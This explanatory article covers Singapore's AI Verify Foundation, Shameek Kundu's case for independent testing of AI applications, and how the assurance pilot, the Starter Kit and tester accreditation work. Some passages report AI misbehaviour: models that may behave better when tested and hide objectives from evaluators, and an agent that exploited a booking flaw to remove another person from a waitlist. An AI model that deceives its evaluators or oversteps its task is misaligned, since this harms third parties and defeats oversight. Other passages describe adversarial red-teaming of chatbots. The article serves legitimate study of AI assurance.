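# Shameek Kundu on building an industry of independent AI testers

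## Kundu's argument for testing AI where it is used

AI assurance is the work of assessing whether an AI system can be trusted for its purpose and reporting the result to people who rely on the system. It includes technical testing, which means running the system on chosen inputs and measuring what it does, as opposed to reviewing an organisation's policies and processes. A company can test its own systems or hire a third-party tester, a firm that neither built nor deployed them. Singapore's government is trying to grow an industry of such firms, and Shameek Kundu led that effort for about a year as executive director of the AI Verify Foundation.

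### A banker who went into testing

Kundu was Group Chief Data Officer at Standard Chartered Bank until 2020, according to the OECD's *Shameek Kundu*, a short profile. He then joined TruEra, a California startup whose software tested and monitored AI models, and led its business development and strategy. SCAI's *Shameek Kundu* (2025), a conference biography, lists him as a co-author of the Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines on responsible AI in finance.

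Kundu took over the Foundation in August 2024, according to Shapefin's *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank Appoints Shameek Kundu as Chief AI Officer*. In May 2025 he spoke about its work at the Asia Tech x Singapore conference, and in June Kevin Werbach interviewed him on the podcast *The Road to Accountable AI*. He soon left for Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, where his appointment as Chief AI Officer took effect on 23 September 2025. CDO Magazine's *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank Appoints Shameek Kundu as Chief AI Officer* (2025) describes the job as leading the bank's AI and data agenda. By May 2026 the Foundation had a new executive director, Lee Wan Sie.

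Kundu sold testing software at TruEra and promoted testing firms at the Foundation, and he now works for a bank that is a possible customer of both. ADCB (2025) announced in October of that year that it was putting AI at the core of its business model. Kundu does not appear to have said anything publicly about testing since joining the bank, so it is unclear whether he hires outside testers there.

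### The Foundation and its owner

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government body, unveiled the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023, according to its *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* (2024). The Foundation is named after AI Verify, a framework for testing AI systems against ethical principles like those the EU, the OECD and Singapore have endorsed. It is a not-for-profit company that IMDA wholly owns. Its mission, according to the Foundation's *About the Foundation*, is to build a community around testing tools and standards, offer "a neutral platform" for collaboration, and spread the use of AI testing.

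"Neutral" can only mean neutral between companies, because the Foundation is an arm of the government. Lee runs it and is also IMDA's Cluster Director for AI Governance and Safety, according to the OECD's *Wan Sie Lee*. This matters because the same public body promotes the testing industry and helps define good testing.

The idea of outside testing predates Kundu's arrival. Aicadium, an AI company owned by the Singapore state investor Temasek, had already called third-party test labs "an essential component of the AI ecosystem" in a statement that appears in IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*. Aicadium was developing such labs itself, so it was partly describing its own product.

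### The earlier version: trust in models

Kundu had been making a related case for years. In *Trustworthy AI in Capital Markets*, an article from his time at TruEra, he wrote that financial firms used AI in many places but rarely in depth. Most had moved past experiments, but few ran models at a scale that made much difference to profits. (Citi's *Building trust in AI for large scale adoption in financial services*, the blurb for a conversation with him, gives his view that the effects so far had been "widespread, shallow, and inconsequential".) He attributed much of this to a lack of trust. AI models were harder to explain than older statistical ones, so staff struggled to justify decisions to colleagues, clients and regulators. The models' reliability also depended on the data they had learned from.

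His comparison was with software in the 1980s, which companies built without the tools for systematic testing, review and monitoring. AI needed what software had since acquired, and he spelled out what a tester should look for:

- **Accuracy** on data that the model has not seen, which he treated as only a start.
- **Conceptual soundness**, meaning that the model has learned relationships that will hold in the real world. A tester brings to light the features that drive its predictions, and human experts judge whether they make sense.
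- **Robustness**, meaning that a small change to the input causes only a small change in the output. A minor correction to a client's record should not transform the client's risk score.
- **Stability** over time, which involves checking whether live data have drifted away from the data used in training.
- **Data quality**, including whether the data represent the population to which a firm will apply the model.

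These are mostly properties of a model and its data. The firm that owns the model checks them with the help of software like TruEra's, and no outside testing firm is involved. In a testimonial for an Intel (2023) case study promoting the product, Kundu said that financial institutions need "the confidence that their models meet customer and regulatory requirements". The Fintech Times' *TruEra* adds that young financial companies, short of risk staff, could automate much of the checking of their own models and leave people to review the answers. That article introduces Kundu at length but carries a journalist's byline, so its wording may not be his.

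### From the model to the application

By 2025, what needed testing had changed. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model on which many applications are built. An application is the system around such a model, including its data sources, instructions, software and users. AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*, a 2026 account of its later work, describes a chatbot that junior doctors at Changi General Hospital use to look up guidelines on diagnosis, treatment and drug doses. A test of the underlying model might show that it can answer many pharmacology questions, but not whether the chatbot finds the right page of the hospital's own guidelines or what it does when two guidelines conflict.

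The fullest statement of the argument is AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the main report on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a 2025 trial that paired deployers (organisations that put AI applications to use) with specialist testers. The Foundation published it while Kundu was in charge, but under its own name, so it is safest to treat the reasoning as the institution's. In outline:

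1. Generative AI can bring very large benefits if public and private organisations adopt it at scale.
2. Adoption of that kind demands much higher quality and reliability from applications than from the general-purpose models underneath them.
3. Work on the safety and capability of models is necessary but not enough to reach that level, because the setting and the added machinery create problems of their own.
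4. Testing therefore has to cover the whole application.

The argument starts by extending Kundu's earlier complaint about finance, that AI is used widely but not deeply, to other sectors. The Foundation observes that many people use large language models (the systems behind chatbots) as personal tools, but says the big gains will come only when health services, banks, utilities and governments build them into their work. This is plausible, but neither the Foundation nor Kundu's earlier article gives evidence that distrust is the main obstacle, rather than cost, messy data or the lack of a profitable use, which a test report would not supply.

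The claim that organisational use sets a higher bar is too broad. The Foundation illustrates it by contrasting a healthcare application, which may have very little tolerance for "hallucination" (a model presenting falsehoods as fact), with an internal helpdesk for employees. But the helpdesk is also an organisational application, and its bar may be fairly low. The bar depends on how serious a mistake would be, and mistakes are often, but not always, more serious in organisational use. The argument needs only the narrower claim that the same model can be good enough for the helpdesk and unfit for healthcare, and that a deployer cannot find out which case applies by testing the model alone.

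The Foundation gives two reasons why model tests fall short, which it calls context and complexity. Context covers the use, the organisation, the industry and cultural expectations. For instance, the technology arm of the Thai bank Kasikorn has an internal chatbot that staff may address in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, or Thai written in Roman letters. A standard English-language benchmark would be a poor test of how well the chatbot handles this range.

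Complexity refers to the parts an application has besides the model. Suppose, for illustration, that an application runs three components in a row: one finds documents, the model writes an answer, and a third looks up a customer's record. Each works 98% of the time, the failures are independent, and any one of them spoils the result. The whole application then works about 94% of the time (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98). A deployer who tested only the model would expect two bad answers in 100, but users would get about six.

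Extra parts can also reduce risk, though the Foundation stresses only the new points of failure. A filter that catches bad answers may make an application safer than the model inside it. Testing only the model can therefore overstate or understate the application's risk, which seems a stronger reason to test the application than the idea that complexity always adds risk.

Testing AI closer to where it is used makes the test more relevant but less reusable. One good test of a foundation model is useful to everybody who builds on it, whereas a test of an application covers a single system in a single configuration and goes out of date when the deployer swaps the model or adds a data source. The Foundation acknowledges this in its 2026 account, which says that assurance has to be continuous. Somebody has to pay for the repeated testing.

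### "Boring and predictable"

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World Gen AI Systems*, a recap of an event on 30 May 2025, describes the aim of this testing as making AI reliable and trustable, "some might even say boring and predictable", for adoption at scale. These are again the Foundation's words, but they fit Kundu's comparison with software well, since people expect ordinary software such as a payroll system to work correctly every month.

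Kundu's older criteria suggest that a system is predictable if its output doesn't change sharply when the input changes slightly, and if somebody notices when conditions no longer match those in which it was tested. Such a system can still make mistakes or word its answers differently each time. A deployer needs to know roughly how often the application fails, and on what kinds of request, so that it can decide where to put a human check. Once the deployer knows this, the application becomes boring. It is easier to build a dull system into a hospital when the staff understand its limits than a more impressive one whose failures are unknown.

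At both TruEra and the Foundation, Kundu seems to have held that organisations hold back on AI because they lack grounds to trust it, and that systematic testing can supply those grounds. His shift from testing models to testing applications probably owes a lot to changes in the technology. A credit-scoring model turns a customer's data into a number, and the model is most of the system. In a chatbot that searches company files, the model is one part among several. The larger change is in who does the testing, which new technology does not explain as easily.

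### Why an outsider?

The pilot required the tester to be a different organisation from the one that had built or deployed the application. The argument above covers adoption, reliability and the limits of model tests, but not why the tester should be independent. A hospital director could accept all of it and still conclude that the hospital should hire more testers of its own.

Kundu's comments on the pilot do not close this gap. Singapore's Economic Development Board quotes him in *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* as saying that the technology is "not good enough for us to blindly trust". He was explaining why testing still needs people. IMDA and the Foundation likewise reported that human experts had been essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. But this is an argument for expertise, and the deployer has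 much of the relevant expertise.

The point about context tends to favour insiders, because the more a failure depends on the setting, the more the tester has to know about that setting. A hospital's own pharmacists can say which dosing errors would injure a patient and which a nurse would catch. An in-house team reads the complaints, can look at confidential records more easily, and can rerun the tests the morning after somebody changes the system. An outside firm has to learn much of this from the deployer, which gives the deployer some influence over what the firm finds.

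An outside tester mainly offers different incentives. People who built a system, or whose managers have promised a launch date, have reasons not to look too hard for faults. A specialist firm may also have seen the same fault at other clients. A company can get some of these benefits from in-house testers if they answer to someone other than the developers. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, has proposed something similar, Risk.net reports in *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*. Sharma wants banks to classify both a generative AI system and the applications built on it as models under their existing risk rules, and to validate them formally before deployment. That would provide the application testing the Foundation wants without a third-party tester.

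The same proposal also shows a limit of in-house testing. Sharma wrote that the recommendation rested on real-time testing, but did not publish the results, "for reasons of confidentiality". The results may be good evidence for people who can see them, but a customer or another bank has only Sharma's word. An outside tester can help if someone other than the client sees the findings. A firm that reports privately to the company paying its fee solves less of the problem than the word "independent" implies, and it has a reason to avoid bad news because it wants to be hired again.

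Testing firms, which sell the service, put their value higher. At the Foundation's 2026 event, Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said that accreditation, in which an outside body formally recognizes a tester as competent, lets such firms prove their competence and independence. April Chin of Resaro, also a testing firm, spoke of an "independent body of evidence" about how a product will perform. Neither remark includes a comparison of what inside and outside testers find in the same application, which would be better evidence. Without one, the case for outside testers looks strongest where a failure harms people other than the deployer who cannot inspect the system themselves, such as patients or a bank's customers. It looks much weaker for the employee helpdesk, where the company mostly suffers from its own mistakes and so has a strong reason to find them.

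## How an outside firm tests an AI application

The Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched it in February 2025 to learn how such firms test applications that organisations actually use. The testing took place in March and April, according to the Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*, and the organisers presented the lessons in May. The participants covered 10 industries and came from Singapore and eight other places. Twelve of the applications served an organisation's own staff, and five served customers or the public.

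The organisers set five ground rules. An application had to contain at least one large language model (LLM) or multimodal model (one that also handles images or sound). It had to be live or intended for launch, which ruled out demonstrations. The testing had to be technical, cover the whole application and be done by an outside firm.

In July 2025 the pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Deployers and testers agree terms between themselves, finish within three months and publish a case study. Participants get no regulatory approval and, despite the programme's name, no software environment to test in, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) puts the total at 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies. The official page, AI Verify Foundation's *Global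 AI Assurance Sandbox*, still showed those figures at the start of December 2026. The total includes the pilot, since AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026. The Sandbox has therefore added 13 published cases to the pilot's 17 in about 17 months.

### Choosing what would count as failure

In the pilot, each deployer decided which risks mattered most. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists inaccurate, incomplete or unstable answers as the most common concern, for 15 of the 17 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use were concerns for nine applications each. The details depended on local circumstances. Fourtitude, which supplies a customer-service chatbot to Malaysian public agencies and utilities, worried that it might offend religious and racial sensitivities. Standard Chartered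 worried that its application for drafting emails to wealthy clients might break the rules on investment advice.

Some pairs began with a long official list of AI risks and rated each one, which helps when a company has to justify its choices to a regulator. Others began by asking what would hurt the deployer or its users, which was often faster. Either way, some risks that deployers rated as important went untested for lack of time, so a good result doesn't cover them.

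Each risk then needs a metric, and metrics that sound alike can measure different things. "Faithfulness", for instance, is a common score for how well an answer sticks to its source documents. One version requires the documents to support every statement, while another requires only that they contradict none. A chatbot that invents a refund rule the documents don't mention would fail the first and pass the second. A score can also mislead if it weights every fact equally. A summary of a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, might get nine facts out of ten right and score 90%, but if the tenth is the number of polyps (the growths that doctors look for), the summary may be useless. The tester needs a doctor to explain which facts matter most.

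### Building and running the cases

Testers in the pilot rarely took their questions from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with agreed answers or marking criteria. Benchmarks suited risks that are much the same everywhere, such as toxic content or insecure code. Testers could not use them to check whether a chatbot answered correctly from a company's private files, because no public question set contains those answers.

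The testers had to find or make their own data, which participants in 13 of the 17 cases called a major challenge. Historical records were scarce, and somebody often had to label them with correct answers or remove personal details. The alternative was synthetic data. Verify AI, which tested an insurer's road-safety chatbot, had an LLM write questions from the document the chatbot draws on. This takes little effort, but the questions will tend to be ones the document answers, and drivers may ask others.

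Synthetic data was even harder to create for specialised fields. PwC needed wealth-management expertise to create realistic samples for Standard Chartered, according to AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025). Resaro, which tested a legal question-answering system for the Sandbox, warns in *Grounding Legal Research* that generic test data miss failures that a legal expert would catch immediately. For example, a newer decision may have superseded an old case. A small change in the framing of a legal question can also change the right answer, so a vague test question may not have a single one to mark against.

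Testers ran three broad kinds of case. Ordinary cases resemble the requests that an application gets every day. Red teaming adds deliberate attacks. Simulation covers unusual but innocent inputs, such as a confused customer's question or a record with missing values. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes how Changi Airport Group hired outside firms to run red teaming and simulation on its airport chatbot. The French firm PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 adversarial prompts in six categories of harmful content, using software that refined its attacks based on the chatbot's replies. Guardrails AI simulated about 100 conversations on each topic that the chatbot covered. It looked for falsehoods, toxic language, and refusals to answer questions that the chatbot had the information to answer. Checking for refusals matters because a chatbot that refused everything would do very well against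 PRISM Eval's attacks.

The failure rate under attack differs from the rate travellers will see. The testing firm AIDX ran into a related problem when it tested a public health chatbot with about 500 benchmark cases and 700 synthetic adversarial ones. The synthetic prompts often did not resemble what real users type, according to AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025). Testers can use such prompts to find a weakness, but not to estimate how often users will encounter it.

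Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, and many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks. Part of the effort went into getting access to the application. Participants in five pairs reported technical trouble connecting to it, and confidentiality, privacy or security rules were an obstacle in five pairs.

### Following one test at Changi General Hospital

Changi General Hospital has an application, separate from its guideline chatbot, that reads colonoscopy reports and the laboratory's findings on tissue samples. It lists the key facts and recommends when the patient should return, following American guidelines. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the hospital saw two main risks, that the application might extract a fact wrongly and that it might recommend something the guidelines do not support. The hospital hoped to use the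 application widely without a person verifying every summary, but it had been scoring summaries with a popular open-source tool and was not sure the scores would agree with its doctors' judgments.

The consulting firm SoftServe tested the application on about 100 anonymised historical reports, for which the hospital and its experts had written down the correct answers. Checking only the final recommendation would have been simplest. SoftServe also looked at the step before it:

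1. It compared eight extracted facts, such as the number and size of polyps, with the experts' answers.
2. It compared the application's recommendation with the experts' recommendation.
3. It checked that the extracted facts were consistent with each other. If the application found no adenomas (a type of polyp), it should not report a size for the largest one.
4. It wrote the guidelines as ordinary computer code, fed in the extracted facts, and checked whether the application's recommendation followed from them.

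SoftServe planned a fifth check, on whether the experts' answers were consistent, but did not run it during the pilot. Without it, an error in those answers could look like a mistake by the application.

The extra steps showed that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, probably because several findings can lead to the same follow-up date. A tester who looked only at recommendations would have marked those cases as correct, although the same misreading could harm a patient whose date depended on that fact. Splitting the task also meant that simple code could do the marking, so a second AI model wasn't needed to judge the summaries. In a few cases, that code failed to account for unusual situations.

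The work took about 30 hours. The hospital and SoftServe kept the accuracy figures confidential, so the best-documented medical test in the pilot has no public result. SoftServe said 100 documents were too few to capture how much such reports vary.

A British study of a similar tool gives an idea of what a result would look like. In *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis of Colonoscopy and Histopathology*, Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues (2026) tested their own system on 100 cases at each of two hospital trusts. Its recommendations were right 96% of the time at one and 93% at the other. Because there were so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 86% to 97%. They also compared the tool's recommendations with the follow-up scheduled for 127 patients, and concluded that it would improve adherence to guidelines, mainly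 by catching patients who would otherwise have had too little follow-up. Zecevic and colleagues were not independent testers, but other hospitals can learn more from their study than from SoftServe's independent test because they published the numbers.

### Grading with another AI

Code can check a polyp count, but it can't assess whether an email has the right tone. For that, testers used human reviewers and LLM judges, which are language models that grade the outputs of another AI system. One method was used in 13 of the 17 cases and the other in 14, but the text and table of the AI Verify Foundation's report disagree about which was which. Human experts are slow and expensive. An LLM judge can grade thousands of answers, but it may follow its instructions badly, and its reasons can be hard to inspect. In a guest article in the report, Leigh Bates of PwC says a judge may also be biased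 if it comes from the same family of models as the application, though PwC had not seen this happen. AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025) describes a judge as workable but unreliable without extra safeguards.

The usual safeguard is calibration, in which humans grade a sample and the tester compares their verdicts with the judge's. Suppose humans find 20 errors in 200 outputs, and the judge catches 16 of them but wrongly flags 9 good outputs.

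- The judge finds 16 of 20 errors, or **80%**.
- It raises 25 flags, of which 16 are right, or **64%**.
- It agrees with the humans on 187 of 200 outputs, or **93.5%**.

The last figure sounds the best but is the least useful, because a judge that approved everything would agree with the humans 90% of the time without catching any errors. The 80% is based on only 20 errors, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

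Calibration also goes out of date. Suppose the deployer fixes most of the faults, so that only 2% of outputs are wrong, and the judge's error rates stay the same. In 1,000 outputs, it would catch 16 of the 20 errors and wrongly flag about 49 good answers, so only about a quarter of its flags would now be right.

At the airport, Guardrails AI adjusted its automated judges over three or four rounds until they matched the criteria it had discussed with the client. Its staff then reviewed a sample by hand. The published account does not give the judges' error rates, so readers cannot repeat the calculations above for the real test.

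### Making sense of the score

AIDX graded the health chatbot's answers from 1, for full compliance with an inappropriate request, to 5, for a refusal that steers the user somewhere safe. It warned that a chatbot could score 4.9 overall and still pose critical risks. For example, the average would be 4.9 if 39 out of 40 answers scored 5 and the other fully complied with an inappropriate request.

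An application can pass every test and still fail in use. Suppose a tester runs 300 cases and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. For an application that handles 10,000 requests a day, that still allows up to about 100 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and representative of real use, so 300 rewordings of ten questions would provide much less evidence.

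A tester needs about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of catching a failure that happens 0.01% of the time. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000 in the pilot report, but that many prompts would give only about a 63% chance of seeing the failure even once. The higher number strengthens Mohiuddin's main point that testers can't find rare failures by brute force and have to search where failures are likely.

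After the tests, someone must decide whether the result is good enough, and the testers had little guidance for this. PRISM Eval measured the average number of steps needed to get undesirable output from the airport chatbot, but the industry has no accepted threshold for "sufficiently robust". PRISM Eval compared the chatbot with bare language models, which lack its filters and documents, and the airport judged the result against its own expectations. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS said that running tests and computing numbers was easy, and that choosing the tests and interpreting the results "was the hard part".

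This is largely why the organisers concluded that human experts were essential throughout. People who knew the field narrowed down the risks, corrected the metrics, labelled data, checked the automated judges and decided what to do about the results. Kundu warned against trusting the technology blindly in The Straits Times in May 2025. Better models may since have taken over some of the labelling and checking, but a hospital still has to decide which mistakes it can accept.

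### What the pilot did not measure

IMDA and the Foundation wanted to learn how people test, and they "sought no access to the actual results" of the tests. The pilot showed that outside firms can get into a working application and test it within weeks. But the organisers could not say how many applications did well or how many serious faults the testers found.

The main report does not compare tested applications with untested ones, or track failures after launch. The organisers did not have two firms test the same application separately to see if they agreed, or compare an outside firm's testing with an in-house team's. The participants volunteered and helped write the published accounts of their own work. Those accounts may still be accurate, but they are weak evidence that outside testing makes applications more reliable.

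The closest thing to such evidence is a retest described in AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*, a Sandbox case about a simulated patient on which medical students practise. Knovel Engineering tested the voicebot, the medical school changed it, and Knovel tested it again. The voicebot had become better at resisting attempts to override its instructions, but its handling of English and Chinese had become less stable. Knovel noted that fixing one issue sometimes caused another. This shows that testing can lead to improvements, but also that a deployer who fixes a fault without a full retest may be worse off than before. The case study gives no failure rates for either round.

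### Claims that behaviour cannot settle

Governments increasingly want evidence that AI systems have no hidden objectives and do not deceive their overseers. Testers mostly judge systems by their outputs, which Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue cannot provide that evidence in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. A model that conceals a bad objective during a test produces the same record as a model that never had one, so running more test cases would not distinguish them. Seth and Sankarapu want testers to be able to examine a model's internal computations as well, though they think the methods for doing so are not yet mature enough to settle the matter. When SoftServe checked the intermediate steps, it read the facts that the model had written down, not its internal computations.

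This argument doesn't apply to most of what the pilot tested. A good sample can support a claim about how often something observable happens, such as "The application extracts the polyp count correctly in at least 95% of reports like these." Seth and Sankarapu accept this, and consider behavioural tests often adequate for bias, specified kinds of robustness and narrow capabilities. They rate Singapore's approach as the strongest of the seven main cases they examined, because many of its claims can be checked this way.

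The argument does apply when a deployer treats a measured rate as a promise that something will never happen. If Vulcan, another of the pilot's testers, had failed to make a manufacturer's chatbot reveal trade secrets, that would have shown only that Vulcan's attacks didn't work. The argument is stronger for agents, which take a series of actions with less supervision, and three of the pilot's applications already had an agentic workflow. Seth and Sankarapu point to experiments in which models distinguished tests from real use. A model that can do this might behave better during tests, and then even an ordinary measured failure rate would be too low. This seems a small worry for the hospital's summaries, since an old colonoscopy report looks much like a new one, but a larger worry for an agent in an artificial test environment.

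They also call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions. An independent party could easily reproduce an accuracy check on the hospital's application if it had the reports and the experts' answers. But as long as the results stay confidential, patients and other hospitals have no accuracy figure to check.

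## Common methods and qualified testers

Outside testers have few agreed methods, so buyers cannot easily compare one firm's results with another's. Buyers also struggle to tell which firms are good. The AI Verify Foundation believes there is no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm, according to EDB (2026), the Singapore government's investment agency. In *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*, Md Nur reports that Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, described buyers as asking "who can I trust as a tester?"

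Examining testers is hard without some agreement on what good testing is. Singapore published voluntary guidelines on testing methods in January 2026, then accredited its first testing firms that October.

### What the pilot's participants asked for

AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* groups the participants' suggestions under four themes:

- Training. They wanted more awareness of the risks, and chances to compare notes on matters ranging from how to alert senior leaders to how to measure the quality of a translation.
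- Standards for what to test and how to test it. The stated aim was "same system, two testers = same outcome". Some also wanted standard metrics, or benchmarks for specific uses.
- Accreditation, for both testing services and testing software.
- Automation, including stable test environments and tools that smaller organisations can afford. Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complained of "too much headache over the cost and complexity".

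The four people the AI Verify Foundation quotes on these themes all work for testing firms, which would gain from a clearer market. According to the Foundation's main report, the organisers had already listed contributions to future standards, a basis for accreditation and better testing tools among the pilot's target outcomes, so participants were partly endorsing an existing plan. Their requests are therefore weak evidence of what deployers want.

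Kundu's own statements address only part of this. In the 2024 press release *H2O.ai collaborates with the AI Verify Foundation to power responsible adoption*, he called "appropriate tools and approaches to AI testing" critical to adoption. He also gave a talk on emerging ways to test agentic systems, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing agentic AI systems in the real world*. His warning against trusting the technology blindly also applies to automated testing.

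Training is the request that has been met least directly so far. Singapore Business Review's *IMDA-IAPP pact expands AI governance training* (2026) describes a three-year partnership that IMDA began in July 2026 with IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. The partnership covers AI governance and data protection, which are useful for writing a company's AI policy, but a tester will not learn from them how to calibrate an LLM judge.

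### Why two testers might disagree

Two competent firms can test the same application and get different results because they chose different questions, metrics or automated judges. The application may also answer the same question differently each time. Participants in three of the 17 pilot cases had trouble repeating their results.

Chance would cause some disagreement even if the firms agreed on everything else. Suppose two firms each run 200 independent cases, and an application passes if it fails no more than 10. If its true failure rate is 3%, each firm will pass it about 96% of the time, and the two will disagree about 8% of the time. If the true rate is 5%, the same as the pass mark, they will disagree nearly half the time.

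So no standard can guarantee the same outcome. Testers could instead report a margin of error, so that buyers could see whether two results really conflict. Running the same questions several times helps show how much the application's answers vary, but not how much the result depends on the choice of questions.

Two firms' results may also match and both be wrong, for example if the firms use the same AI judge and it misses a certain kind of error.

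There is also a commercial obstacle. Testers on ten of the pilot's applications used their own proprietary platforms, and some testers did not want to publish much about their methods, particularly their attacks. Their reluctance is understandable, because the methods are part of what they sell, and a developer who knows the attacks might block those and little else. But a firm that keeps its method secret will find it hard to show that a competitor would have found the same thing.

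### The Starter Kit

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines, is the main attempt at a common method. The 2025 consultation draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts (inputs designed to get around an application's safeguards). Version 1.0 followed feedback from more than 60 companies and added a fifth risk, bias in decision making.

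The procedure has three steps. The organisation first decides which risks are relevant, how much to test each one, and what score would be good enough. It then runs the tests, and finally compares the results with those scores and decides what to fix. IMDA recommends testing the output of the whole application and then its components. Component tests help locate faults, and they can also show when the application reached the right answer in the wrong way, as SoftServe found with the colonoscopy reports.

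No public benchmark will show whether a bank chatbot that can look up customers' accounts leaks data, because that depends on what data the chatbot can reach. A tester following the guidelines would work out which kinds of data are sensitive, try to extract them, and record how often the chatbot leaks each kind and how much effort that takes. The tester would also check that the chatbot still helps customers with legitimate requests. The tester could examine a filter by trying it on its own, or by removing it and seeing whether leaks increase.

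IMDA describes two tests for bias that can give different results. Perturbation testing changes one attribute, such as a job applicant's sex, and checks whether the decision changes. Parity testing compares outcomes across groups. A hiring tool that ignores sex but penalises career breaks could pass the first test and fail the second, if women in the sample have had more breaks. The deployer still has to decide what would be fair.

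IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one, with more attention to unusual cases when the risk is higher. Samples this small would be a poor basis for trusting a chatbot with drug doses. A chatbot that passes 50 out of 50 independent tests could still have a true failure rate of nearly 6%, and one that passes 200 out of 200 could have a rate of about 1.5% (both at 95% confidence).

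IMDA also rejects a universal pass mark and leaves each organisation to set its own threshold. This seems right, but it means two companies can both claim "baseline safety and reliability" after meeting very different standards, so their verdicts aren't comparable even though the guidelines make the process more uniform.

In October 2026 IMDA released a second kit, for agents. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists its four steps: identifying risks, designing tests, analysing results and logs, and continuing to monitor and retest. Testers examine what an agent did along the way as well as the outcome. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class. Instead of simply booking, the agent discovered a flaw in the reservation software and took another person off the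 waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place could have missed this.

### Moonshot and its grades

Moonshot is the AI Verify Foundation's open-source testing toolkit, and IMDA plans to add the Starter Kit's recommended tests to it gradually. The Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* gives an example in which the user connects Moonshot to the application, picks a "cookbook" (a set of tests, in this case for data disclosure), connects an LLM to act as judge, and chooses how many prompts to run. Moonshot then produces a detailed report and a grade from A to E.

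This makes basic testing much easier for a company without specialists, which is part of what participants wanted from automation. It does not yet cover all of the guidance. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the four risks from the draft but not bias. In January 2026 IMDA was still developing its benchmarks for Singapore's facts, law and undesirable content. It planned no benchmarks for bias or data leakage, which it considers too dependent on context.

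The letter grade is also less comparable than it looks. An A from 50 prompts is weaker evidence than an A from 500, and a different judge might give a B. The testing firm Resaro has a five-level scale, the AI Solutions Quality Index. A buyer cannot convert between the two scales unless somebody has applied both to the same applications.

A more promising compromise may be to standardise tests for one type of application at a time. IMDA worked with Singapore Airlines and Resaro to test the airline's search assistant, which finds documents and has an LLM write an answer from them. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* sets out the method as a reference for testers of similar assistants. These testers would still need their own questions and correct answers, but could measure the same things in the same way. But somebody has to write and maintain a separate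 method for each common type of application.

### Accrediting the testers

Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, nearly eight months after Kundu's appointment in Abu Dhabi took effect. The programme has since opened, and Chee reports that Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, named the first five accredited firms on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

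AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the rules for accrediting testers. Applicants must offer technical testing of generative AI applications as a service. A firm that only sells testing software does not qualify, although pilot participants had asked for software accreditation as well. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

The Foundation checks the specific testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. It also looks at the firm's track record, finances and capacity. A deployer that needs regular retests has reason to care whether the tester will still be in business next year, although financial health is a poor measure of technical skill.

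Applicants must also show "a commitment of business activity in Singapore". This requirement has more to do with building a local industry than with competence. It could exclude a good foreign firm with no plans to do business there, so an unaccredited tester is not necessarily a worse one. Asenion, Advai and Ernst & Young had shown interest by May but were not among the first five. The published accounts don't say whether they applied.

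Accreditation applies only to a defined area. Ng said it doesn't mean the firm can test every kind of AI system or that the systems it tests are safe. The Foundation warns that emergent risks, differences in deployment and problems with connections to third-party systems fall outside the scope of an assessment. An assessment also doesn't cover later changes to the system, and the buyer remains responsible for the remaining risks.

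Some of these exclusions are ordinary legal caution. But they also cover differences in deployment and connections to other systems, which make up much of the context and complexity that the Foundation cited as reasons to test whole applications. A buyer who wants these tested should check that the contract includes them, rather than rely on the tester's accreditation.

The programme also accredits firms, though much of the skill belongs to individuals. A firm could lose its two best testers a month after accreditation and keep its status until renewal. Britain may pay more attention to individuals. The government launched an assurance consortium with BCS, a professional body for people who work in IT, after the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance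 Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

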